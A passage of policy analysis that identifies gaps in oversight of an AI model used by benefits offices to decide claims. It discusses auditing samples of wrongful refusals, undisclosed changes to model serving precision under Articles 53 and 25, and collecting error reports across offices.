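The most important gap is that none of these rules specifically requires anyone to review a random sample of the assistant's decisions to find out whether they were correct. The supplier must analyse relevant data, but it doesn't have the correct answers. The office, which must monitor operation, can follow the instructions without checking any accepted recommendations. Both could therefore comply fully and still miss people who were wrongly refused and never appealed. The office can close this gap by reviewing its weekly sample of 400 cases, which takes about 100 hours.

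No one is clearly required to tell customers about ordinary changes in how a model is served, either. If a host reduces a model's numerical precision from 16 to 8 bits, Article 53 doesn't require anyone to disclose it, and the change isn't an incident unless serious harm follows. The written agreement under Article 25 could cover such changes if the supplier asks for this.

Comparing errors across offices is harder to arrange by contract because many organisations must take part. Market surveillance authorities will receive reports of serious incidents, but not of the individual wrongful refusals that together might reveal a shared fault. A national benefits ministry could collect reports of these refusals, since it already deals with every office and knows the rules.
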